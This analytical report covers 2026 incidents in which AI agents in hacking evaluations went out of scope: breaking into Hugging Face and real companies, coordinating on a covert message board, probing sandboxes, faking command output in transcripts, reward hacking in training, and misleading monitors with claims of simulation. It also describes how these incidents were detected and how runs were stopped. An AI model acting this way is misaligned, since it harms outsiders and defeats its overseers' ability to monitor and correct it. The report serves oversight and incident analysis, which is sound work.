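Neither Anthropic nor AISI specified in its prompts what the agents could do on the open internet. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. In Kouremetis's study, strict rules reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, which provides some support for this view.

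OpenAI's case is the main counterevidence. Its instructions did restrict agents to one flaw, and METR found that the agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. The rule, and the check they thought came with it, gave them something new to defeat. Kouremetis saw a milder form of this under stricter prompts, where the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

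Missing instructions are also only part of the explanation. A human security tester wouldn't need a written rule against inventing people to deceive a stranger. The lack of such a rule in the prompt mattered because the model didn't apply that limit on its own.

### Long runs and models that don't give up

Developers want agents that keep going when a task is difficult, and testers give them large budgets to find out the most they can do. Both make an agent more likely to eventually try something outside the scope. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. The more reasoning it allowed them, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

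Part of the reason is that longer runs give an agent more chances to go beyond its task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance in each hour of trying something it shouldn't. It would do so at least once in about 2% of two-hour runs, the length ExploitGym allowed, and in about 29% of 34-hour runs, which is about how long the worst run at AISI lasted.

OpenAI also designed its research model to be unusually persistent. But agents can go beyond their tasks without being stuck for long. The Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious package had settled on its plan early in the run.

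The harness can keep a model working when it would otherwise stop, as in Anthropic's January incident, where an error prevented the agent from quitting. OpenAI's agents could have stopped, but they saw no obvious way to tell a person that something was wrong. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others couldn't see whom to tell. A few treated the message board as the authority to report to.

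### Habits learned in training

Developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning, which makes agents more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, including shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, describes taking such shortcuts, known as reward hacking, as a problem that developers have to prevent by designing training tasks carefully.

When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it found new ways they had cheated. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward.

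In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice version of a social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. It earned a reward as well. The task was broken in much the same way as the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and the reward taught the agent that a broken task can be solved by going outside the rules. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it is hard to make sure every task can be solved as intended.

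OpenAI measured how often this sort of probing occurred and found that it increased over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. The increase alone doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, because a model also becomes more skilled during training and may find openings it would have missed before. The examples make the explanation more convincing, because in them OpenAI saw the model probe the infrastructure and receive a reward for it.

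The research model may have learned about the server it later exploited. OpenAI says it trained these agents while other agents were already using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet. In one training run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

In AISI's July study, every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate differed between developers and didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, as we would expect if training is an important cause. AISI thinks this means that the details of training matter a great deal, including the training meant to make models behave well. AISI's monitor misses some cheating, so the rates are minimum estimates.

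Cheating learned in training may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

*Your AIs don't do what you want*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and claims that a trained model follows whatever policy scored well with graders during training rather than pursuing the user's objective, and that it may keep trying to guess what a grader would reward after its release. The attack on Hugging Face fits this claim well, because hundreds of agents were trying to satisfy a check that they had only read about and that OpenAI wasn't using.

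A model that cared only about its own score wouldn't do what some agents did in the attack, which was to volunteer for experiments that were likely to ruin their scores in order to collect information for the others. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it suspects that they carried this habit over to unofficial channels. Lu and Bengio suggest that behaviour that doesn't serve the user's goal may instead come from human drives that models pick up by imitating human writing. OpenAI's explanation has more evidence in this case, because the company found agents using improvised channels in its training records.

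### The example of other agents

OpenAI also lists messages between agents among the causes of its incident. For example, one agent wrote "peers doing it", and the attack grew quickly once a working method had been posted.

The agents that joined in might all have made the same choice independently, without following each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on tasks with an automatic check, and Vaid controlled what they could see of their teammates' work.

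When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

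Vaid's agents were cheating on a check, which is very different from breaking into a company. But the experiments make it likely that the message board changed what OpenAI's agents were willing to do, as well as what they could do. A message board can't explain every case, because Anthropic's agents broke into real systems without one.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. A month later, OpenAI wrote that its incident "reflects misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". The companies were describing different events, so they could both be right. The table compares the conditions in the main cases.

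| Condition | Anthropic's first three incidents | AISI | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents believed their targets were simulated | Yes, at least at first | Mixed evidence | No |
| Task broken or unsolved | In one incident, after the target shut down | In some runs | Usually, for agents on the message board |
| Prompt left out important limits | Yes | Yes | No, it restricted the method |
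| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Blocked, but agents broke through |

The problem does not seem to have been purely operational, because learning the facts did not always make an agent stop. Opus 4.7 recognised its target as real and carried on. Anthropic's research model did stop, but only after it had broken into a company. OpenAI's agents had no comparable misunderstanding.

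The environment also can't explain why models behaved differently in the same scenarios. In AISI's later simulations, some models often tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders, while others never or almost never did.

Agents have also gone beyond their tasks in ordinary use, not just in badly configured tests. Lu and Bengio point to a case in Australia, where a man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places in the booking system, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. Nobody had told it to do that, and it couldn't restore the booking afterwards.

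The operational explanation still accounts for a good deal. No agent could have harmed an outsider from a properly isolated test, and in January the agent only kept going because the harness prevented it from quitting. OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a model that behaves well only with the right instructions is still a risk if someone leaves them out of a test.

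OpenAI's word "outlier" is too generous, because the agents' behaviour was not unusual. OpenAI had found agents probing infrastructure throughout training, and its researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The scale of the attack was unusual, as was the combination of impossible tasks, huge budgets and a shared server.

Lu and Bengio combine the two readings. They class missing isolation and poor monitoring as failures of the system, cheating and deception as failures of the model, and continuing despite signs that something is wrong as both. This is the most sensible way to divide the blame, because the operational faults explain how the agents reached strangers, and the models' dispositions explain why some agents continued and others stopped. Anthropic also moved away from its first reading in September, when it withdrew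 the July judgement.

### How often current models cheat

The best models released since then rarely cheat on ordinary work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example of what counts as cheating. An agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines scores from the tracker with scores that InternetUA reported.

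| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest scores now belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers whose models did the most damage in the summer. The wide range of scores suggests that models can become more capable without cheating often. Google's models score anywhere from 8.0% to 62.8%, so it's hard to predict a model's score from its developer.

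The scores don't show how these models would behave in a test like the ones that went wrong, because Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks, whereas many of OpenAI's agents in July had impossible tasks and days to spend on them. The same model can behave very differently from one test to the next. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, cites a finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. Yet in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit its impossible task.

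A low rate can also produce many cases when a developer runs enough tests. OpenAI's testing in July involved at least 20,000 runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of that many runs, it would cheat in 160. Most of those would probably harm nobody outside the test, but in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

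## How evaluators noticed the incidents and stopped the runs

In the main cases of 2026, nobody at the testing organisation was watching the runs closely enough to see an agent go outside the scope of its test. AISI found out within about three days, OpenAI took more than a week, and Anthropic took months. The first signs came from general security tools or from another company's announcement.

### Signals and delays

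On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. The staff running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change it had proposed on GitHub. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI says a monitor designed for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

AISI noticed this run partly by luck. The agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, it might have kept to ordinary web traffic, which AISI had allowed. AISI mentions no alarm from the other nine runs that went wrong.

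OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests to the systems that control access rights in its own research network. Nothing yet connected the alert with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The connection emerged on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out. According to OpenAI, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside account the agents had used for storage, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

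Anthropic had no alarm to alert it to the incidents. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old records, and on 24 July it identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The January incident was not discovered until August.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website. OpenAI probably learned of this incident because it had disclosed another one.

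| Case | What alerted the tester | Start of the activity | Delay before the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Outgoing Tor traffic | 25 July | About 3 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unusual requests in OpenAI's own network | 11 July, for the intrusion itself | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | A search of old records | April, for the earliest | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | A later search | January | About 7 months |

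Outsiders sometimes reacted much faster. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about it, and Hugging Face locked out its attackers without knowing who they were. But testers can't count on outsiders to notice. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### OpenAI's missed chances

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents getting online when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled the outage in July still didn't understand the significance of the message board, or even know that it existed.

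On 27 June, a security tool reported a port sweep in the research network. A port sweep systematically checks what services other machines offer, and is often an early step in an attack. Responders traced it to agents working on ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

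The responders failed more in judgement than in detection. They had found the right agents and the right server, and the agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory only the evening before. The responders seem to have missed the takeover, since OpenAI reports finding the unauthorised accounts only on 5 July. Agents first ran their own commands on the server on 29 June, two days after the decision. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented that and the outage that followed.

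OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. Perhaps a port sweep looked normal for a hacking test, and the activity seemed confined to the company's own network.

The outage gave OpenAI another chance to notice what the agents were doing. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and found clear evidence that agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 the next morning, and OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer the same day.

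OpenAI's response would have been competent for an ordinary break-in, but the intruders were its own agents, and it was about to start thousands more. When cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, the company had fixed the flaw it knew about but didn't understand why the agents had looked for one. The rebuilt server had blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, which may have made the repair look successful, but an agent got through just after midnight on 8 July.

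The alert of 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The technical report describes this as "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but five and a half hours had passed since the alert. At 14:43 the agents read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They took control of an underlying machine at about 16:00 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

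OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" is the right word for 27 June, when staff already knew about the message board and the misuse of the server.

### What stopping involved

AISI had the simplest job because it had only 122 runs to stop, each in its own virtual machine, and no agent had tried to break into its other systems. Within an hour of the alarm, it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Stopping the runs didn't remove the accounts and code that the agents had left on GitHub, so AISI and GitHub had to remove them separately.

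OpenAI's agents had spread much further, and its response took ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began ending the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disabled 311 message-board repositories and at first denied research sandboxes all outbound network access |
| By 23 July | Shut down the known workloads that used the research model's family, and locked away the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
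| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more version from the same family |

Stopping the runs was not enough, because the agents' access could continue after the runs ended. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign credentials. On 19 July, a different internal model found the key on the server and used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking individual credentials would have achieved little while the key still worked, so OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems instead.

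Withdrawing a model can be hard. On 29 July, OpenAI found a version still running after it had reported all workloads using that model family as shut down. The version handled little traffic and had escaped notice.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had delayed Astra, its next model, while it reviewed its safety practices.

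Anthropic discovered its incidents long after the runs had ended, so it had no agents to stop. On 23 July it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations to prevent further incidents. By then it had found transcripts in which Claude might have got online, but it had not yet identified a break-in. Irregular also paused its evaluations after finding the fault.

AISI, by contrast, started a new test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The test included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and gave the agents open internet access with no live monitor. AISI didn't yet know about Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's disclosure was reason enough to review the test before it began.

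### Who decided, and when tests restarted

The decision on 27 June was based on advice from OpenAI's on-call staff. After 19 July, teams from across the company worked on the response and reported regularly to executives. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have since overseen the investigation and the fixes. OpenAI doesn't name who approved the 7 July restart. It now plans to set out who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

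OpenAI's conditions for restarting tests have become much stricter. In early July, it restarted them after repairing Artifactory and limiting the requests agents could make to it. In late August, it was approving each type of work separately, restricting the network and the prompt, and requiring monitoring and review. Any training or evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol now needs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Models in Astra's class need this monitor whenever they use tools. When OpenAI published its technical report, ExploitGym was still off, and lower-risk hacking tests were not automatically cleared to resume.

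Anthropic restarted its internal tests by the end of August, after building a live monitor, searching recent test records for escapes and moving its riskiest hacking tests into stronger sandboxes. Tests by outside partners resumed under practices that include live monitoring and a check that each task can be solved. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand.

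In early July, OpenAI checked only that it had closed a known hole. The later conditions also require a tester to notice when an agent finds another. That is a better standard for these agents because they found several holes in the same server.

### From an alert to a pause

OpenAI's new procedure has five steps, the last of which is still under development:

1. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and looks for signs of trouble, such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.
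2. When the monitor flags something, an automated system notifies security and research staff. The target is to do this within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts, for example when an agent crosses a critical security boundary, page staff at any time of day or night. They can end the run.
4. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
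5. If nobody responds within a short time, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI's eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

Step four would have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run. Under step four, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong to keep it going, and they couldn't have found any because their own investigation had confirmed the alarm.

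The time limits are short enough to stop some attacks but too long for others. If staff used the full 30 minutes twice, an hour would pass between the flag and the pause. On 19 July, a pause an hour after the flag would have stopped the runs at 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. But on 11 July, agents took 26 minutes to get credentials out of Hugging Face and post them on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them.

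When Anthropic's live monitor detects an agent aggressively probing its sandbox or unexpectedly getting online, it blocks the action before it executes, ends the task and then alerts a person. This is safer than alerting a person first when a single action, such as publishing a malicious package, can do the damage. But a false alarm ends the run before anyone has checked the alarm.

Anthropic uses a modified version in training, because a model might otherwise learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to behave.

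Anthropic also asks outside testers to describe the test's scope to their monitor. A monitor needs this in a hacking test because an attack on the right machine can look identical to an attack on a stranger's. Anthropic wants these monitors to cover the model's thinking too, but outside testers may see only a summary of it, as AISI's case showed.

AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope while a test is running.

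### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Reading an agent's reasoning helps most when the agent describes its plans honestly. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the records of its first three incidents. These included an existing monitor that reads transcripts after the fact and auto mode, a feature of its coding product that checks actions before they run.

| Agent | After-the-fact monitor | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked |
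|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning visible, about 50% without it | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm | 7% |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Flagging one per cent of the actions in a run of well over a thousand would produce a dozen or more flags, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably still have missed the incident. Hiding the reasoning would have prevented these claims from misleading the monitor, but the research model's actions alone didn't look harmful to the monitor. A tester could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and act if either flagged a problem.

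The filters on Anthropic's released products would have stopped all three agents almost immediately, but mainly because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic says its new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but the company built the monitor in response to them, so they are a fairly easy test.

OpenAI's agents were much more open in their reasoning, even when they planned to deceive the scorer. METR found that they also faked the results of some commands in their own transcripts, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded a command that didn't do what it appeared to do. A monitor could miss the trick if it saw only the command and not the agent's reasoning, which might explain it.

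Unusual traffic, a port sweep, an outage and strange requests for access set off the alarms in June and July. These alarms didn't rely on the agents' reasoning, so an agent can't explain them away in its chain of thought. OpenAI is adding more sensors of this kind, along with tripwires meant to catch intruders.

### Would OpenAI have had a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems." The breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July.

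That claim is fairly modest, because the agents had been getting online since just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the breach. An alert only slightly more than a day before the breach would have come too late for Modal's customer, whose container the agents took over on 9 July. OpenAI doesn't say which action would have triggered the alert, so it could also have come much earlier.

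The number of agents makes the claim more believable. Within three hours of the main message board's start on 8 July, 53 agents had posted on it. Even a monitor with only a 5% chance of flagging each agent would have had about a 93% chance of flagging at least one, if those chances were independent.

OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to catch this type of behaviour while investigating the attack, so a test on the same incident is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch something unfamiliar. OpenAI also hasn't said how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged, and METR's investigation didn't cover the claim.

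OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and investigated it correctly, but they let the run continue. The claimed extra day would therefore have helped only if the new rule on pausing had also been in force.

Existing technology may have been enough. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its major training runs, but it hadn't turned these monitors on for the evaluations that led to the attack.

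### Six real cases and 141 false alarms

Bad runs are so rare in a large testing programme that even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006. A monitor that caught 95% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would, on average, catch 5.7 of the six and flag 141 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 26 would be real.

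If staff spent half an hour on each false alarm, they would need about 70 hours. That is manageable if the alarms are spread over six months, at fewer than one a day. The greater danger is that people who have seen 25 false alarms in a row will dismiss the next alarm too quickly. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated checks on training tasks as false positives and left flawed tasks in use.

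The same monitor would perform very differently in the tests where many agents misbehaved. The table assumes that OpenAI started 20,000 runs, the lowest number consistent with "tens of thousands", and counts each of the 1,200 agents on the message board as a bad run.

| Testing programme | Runs | Bad runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 141,006 | 6 | 5.7 | 141 | 4% |
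| AISI's July test | 122 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 99% |
| OpenAI's July runs | 20,000 | 1,200 | 1,140 | 19 | 98% |

OpenAI's difficulty would have been the number of real alarms. Staff can't investigate more than a thousand runs one at a time while the agents are still working, so they need a way to stop a whole group at once. OpenAI is building tools to halt runs by type of agent or test.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless readers know whether it applies to runs or to single actions. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic described in detail had about 2,000 actions. If a monitor checked each one separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 86% of harmless runs of that length, assuming its errors were independent. To keep the rate at 0.1% per run, it could wrongly flag only about one in two million harmless actions.

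A monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent across runs. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs involved the same model attacking the same company in similar ways, so a monitor that missed one might well have missed all four.

### The cost of stopping too readily

Ending a single run by mistake wastes little money. GPT-5.4 cost about $25 per task on ExploitGym, so wrongly ending 141 such runs would waste roughly $3,500. Runs that last more than a day cost more, but a tester can pause them while someone checks the alarm, then resume most of the work.

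The effect on the test results is more serious. A hacking test is supposed to measure how inventive and persistent an agent is, and those qualities also make the agent look suspicious. Suppose an agent would solve 50 out of 100 tasks, but it takes an unusual route in ten of them and the monitor wrongly ends those runs. Its score falls to 40, and the developer may choose weaker safeguards than the model needs. Testers switch off cyber classifiers for the same reason. They can reduce the problem by having a person review each stopped run and reporting those runs separately instead of counting them as failures.

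Halting a whole class of tests is far more disruptive. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before its release, so a two-day halt could use up most of that time. If the developer kept to its release date, the model would reach the public with less testing. OpenAI says its own pauses have come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research."

It therefore makes sense to stop individual runs on weak evidence and to require stronger evidence before halting a whole programme. The evidence OpenAI had on 27 June was strong enough at least to pause the ExploitGym run. Pausing it would have delayed the results of one benchmark.

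## Searching old records and letting outsiders investigate

Nothing alerted Anthropic when Claude broke into real companies, so it had to find the break-ins afterwards by searching the records of old runs, which is called a retrospective review. Other testers began their own reviews over the summer, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each agreed to let METR investigate.

### How a retrospective review works

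In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions, tools and limits the agent started with. They can be hard to reconstruct because the test's designer, the builder of the harness and the model's developer may each have supplied some of the instructions. A reviewer, like a live monitor, needs the inputs to tell an attack within the test's scope from an attack on an uninvolved third party.

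The reviewer then has to choose which runs to search. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to find the hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search was quick, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, before METR had started work, and found the January break-in in the missing set.

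Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training, from tests unrelated to hacking, and from helper agents started by other agents. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. The scan looked only for contact with the outside world, so Mythos 5's claims about a simulation, which had misled one of Anthropic's monitors, couldn't affect it. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

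People still have to read what the software flags. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when an event is rare and serious, such as an agent deleting a database, the flagged cases are easy to check by hand, so reviewers should try to miss as few events as possible. Reviewers of old records can therefore accept more false alarms than would be acceptable in live monitoring, where each one may interrupt a harmless run. After its own incident, AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of all 122 runs.

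The last step is to compare the transcripts with network logs, which record the connections a machine made. A transcript contains only what passed between the model and its tools, so if an agent starts a program that keeps contacting other systems in the background, the transcript may show just the command that started it. Anthropic admitted in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

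Before the summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Sampling usually catches common problems but often misses rare ones. A developer that checked one run in ten at random would have had a 53% chance of missing all six bad runs that Anthropic reported in July.

Other searches have found less. Anthropic looked through recent internal evaluations and found several badly configured sandboxes that its models had taken advantage of, but no case in which this compromised an outside system. METR (2026), which also tests agents, reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. AISI said the same month that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed at the time.

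### What six runs in 141,006 means

Six bad runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every future run carried that risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000, or about 35%.

Six is a small number to base a rate on. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. The risk over 10,000 runs would then be between 14% and 60%.

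But the runs were not independent, because four of the six came from the scenario in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Every run of that scenario was dangerous once it was online and its fictional target had a real namesake, while a run in a properly sealed sandbox carried very little risk.

One way to allow for this is to count the three incidents instead of the six runs. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, which lowers the chance of an incident in the next 10,000 runs to about 19%. The expected number of bad runs stays the same, though, because each incident would involve two on average.

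The three incidents shared a cause in Irregular's open connections, so the 35% figure is a poor forecast for any particular batch of tests. The chance of an incident should be much lower for a developer that has properly sealed its sandboxes, and close to 100% for one that runs a faulty scenario thousands of times.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. But about 98% of those transcripts contained no sign of internet access, so the low rate offers little reassurance about what happens when an agent does get online.

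### Why the true number may be higher

A review gives only a minimum count of bad runs, because it can miss some. If a search catches 60% of bad runs and finds six, there were probably about ten. Nobody knows what share Anthropic's July search caught, but the January incident showed that it didn't catch all of them.

The September search did better, finding all four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence that it would catch others. A search that caught two incidents in three would still find all four about a fifth of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they were the cases it was most likely to catch.

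"Similar or worse severity" also does not rule out smaller incidents. Anthropic disclosed some in October, including the visa applications, which became known because the State Department reported them. Either the September search didn't cover those runs or Anthropic didn't consider them serious enough to count.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the search a forensic exercise that almost no other developer could run. The work involved is a real obstacle for a large developer, but a small tester has far fewer records to search. The article also describes an incentive not to search. Duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, so a company that never searches its records may have nothing to report.

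### What a transcript can prove

Finding the right run doesn't settle why the agent acted as it did. In July, Anthropic relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning when it said they had acted on a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. In September, after testing that explanation in other ways, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims.

The most informative method was resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the old transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence available to it, and checked whether it acted differently.

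- When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- The internal research model had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. In most of the reruns, it continued the attack.
- Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

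The result for the research model undermines one of the few encouraging findings from July, that the newest of the three models had behaved best. Anthropic now thinks that model's decision to stop may have been luck. A transcript records only one of the many paths the agent could have taken, so a reviewer who reads just one can easily mistake luck for reliably good behavior.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original's commands, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise the results as signs of a real system than the original had been during the run. This supports Anthropic's view that the model's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let it continue.

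Asking the model directly was less reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that, in their simulations of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said under direct questioning that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because otherwise evaluators could excuse almost anything a model did if it wrote that nothing was real.

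These reviews depend on accurate transcripts. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated at OpenAI. The alterations METR saw were small, but reviewers can't know in advance which parts of a record to distrust, so they need records that the agents can't access. A tester could copy every command and connection to a separate system as it happens, and give the agents no credentials for that system. Other companies' records can also serve as a check, as Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack did.

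Keeping the records on a company's security systems may not be enough, because OpenAI's agents also obtained credentials for part of its security monitoring. According to its *Updates*, METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

Complete records may also become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Investigators depend on many of the same properties, above all on reasoning that people can read and that reflects what the agent is doing.

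### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation so far is the one METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They spent a total of six days there between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back in early August, after they raised questions in their first report about how it had put together the data, and again in mid-August to fill gaps they had noted in their second report. METR says the broader datasets from these return visits greatly strengthened its report.

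By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, plus about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning, whereas AISI had only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning.

Three people couldn't read that much in the time they had, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, even though it had taken part in the attack. One AI reader didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive in presenting its malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless. The investigators had a second AI reader check the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

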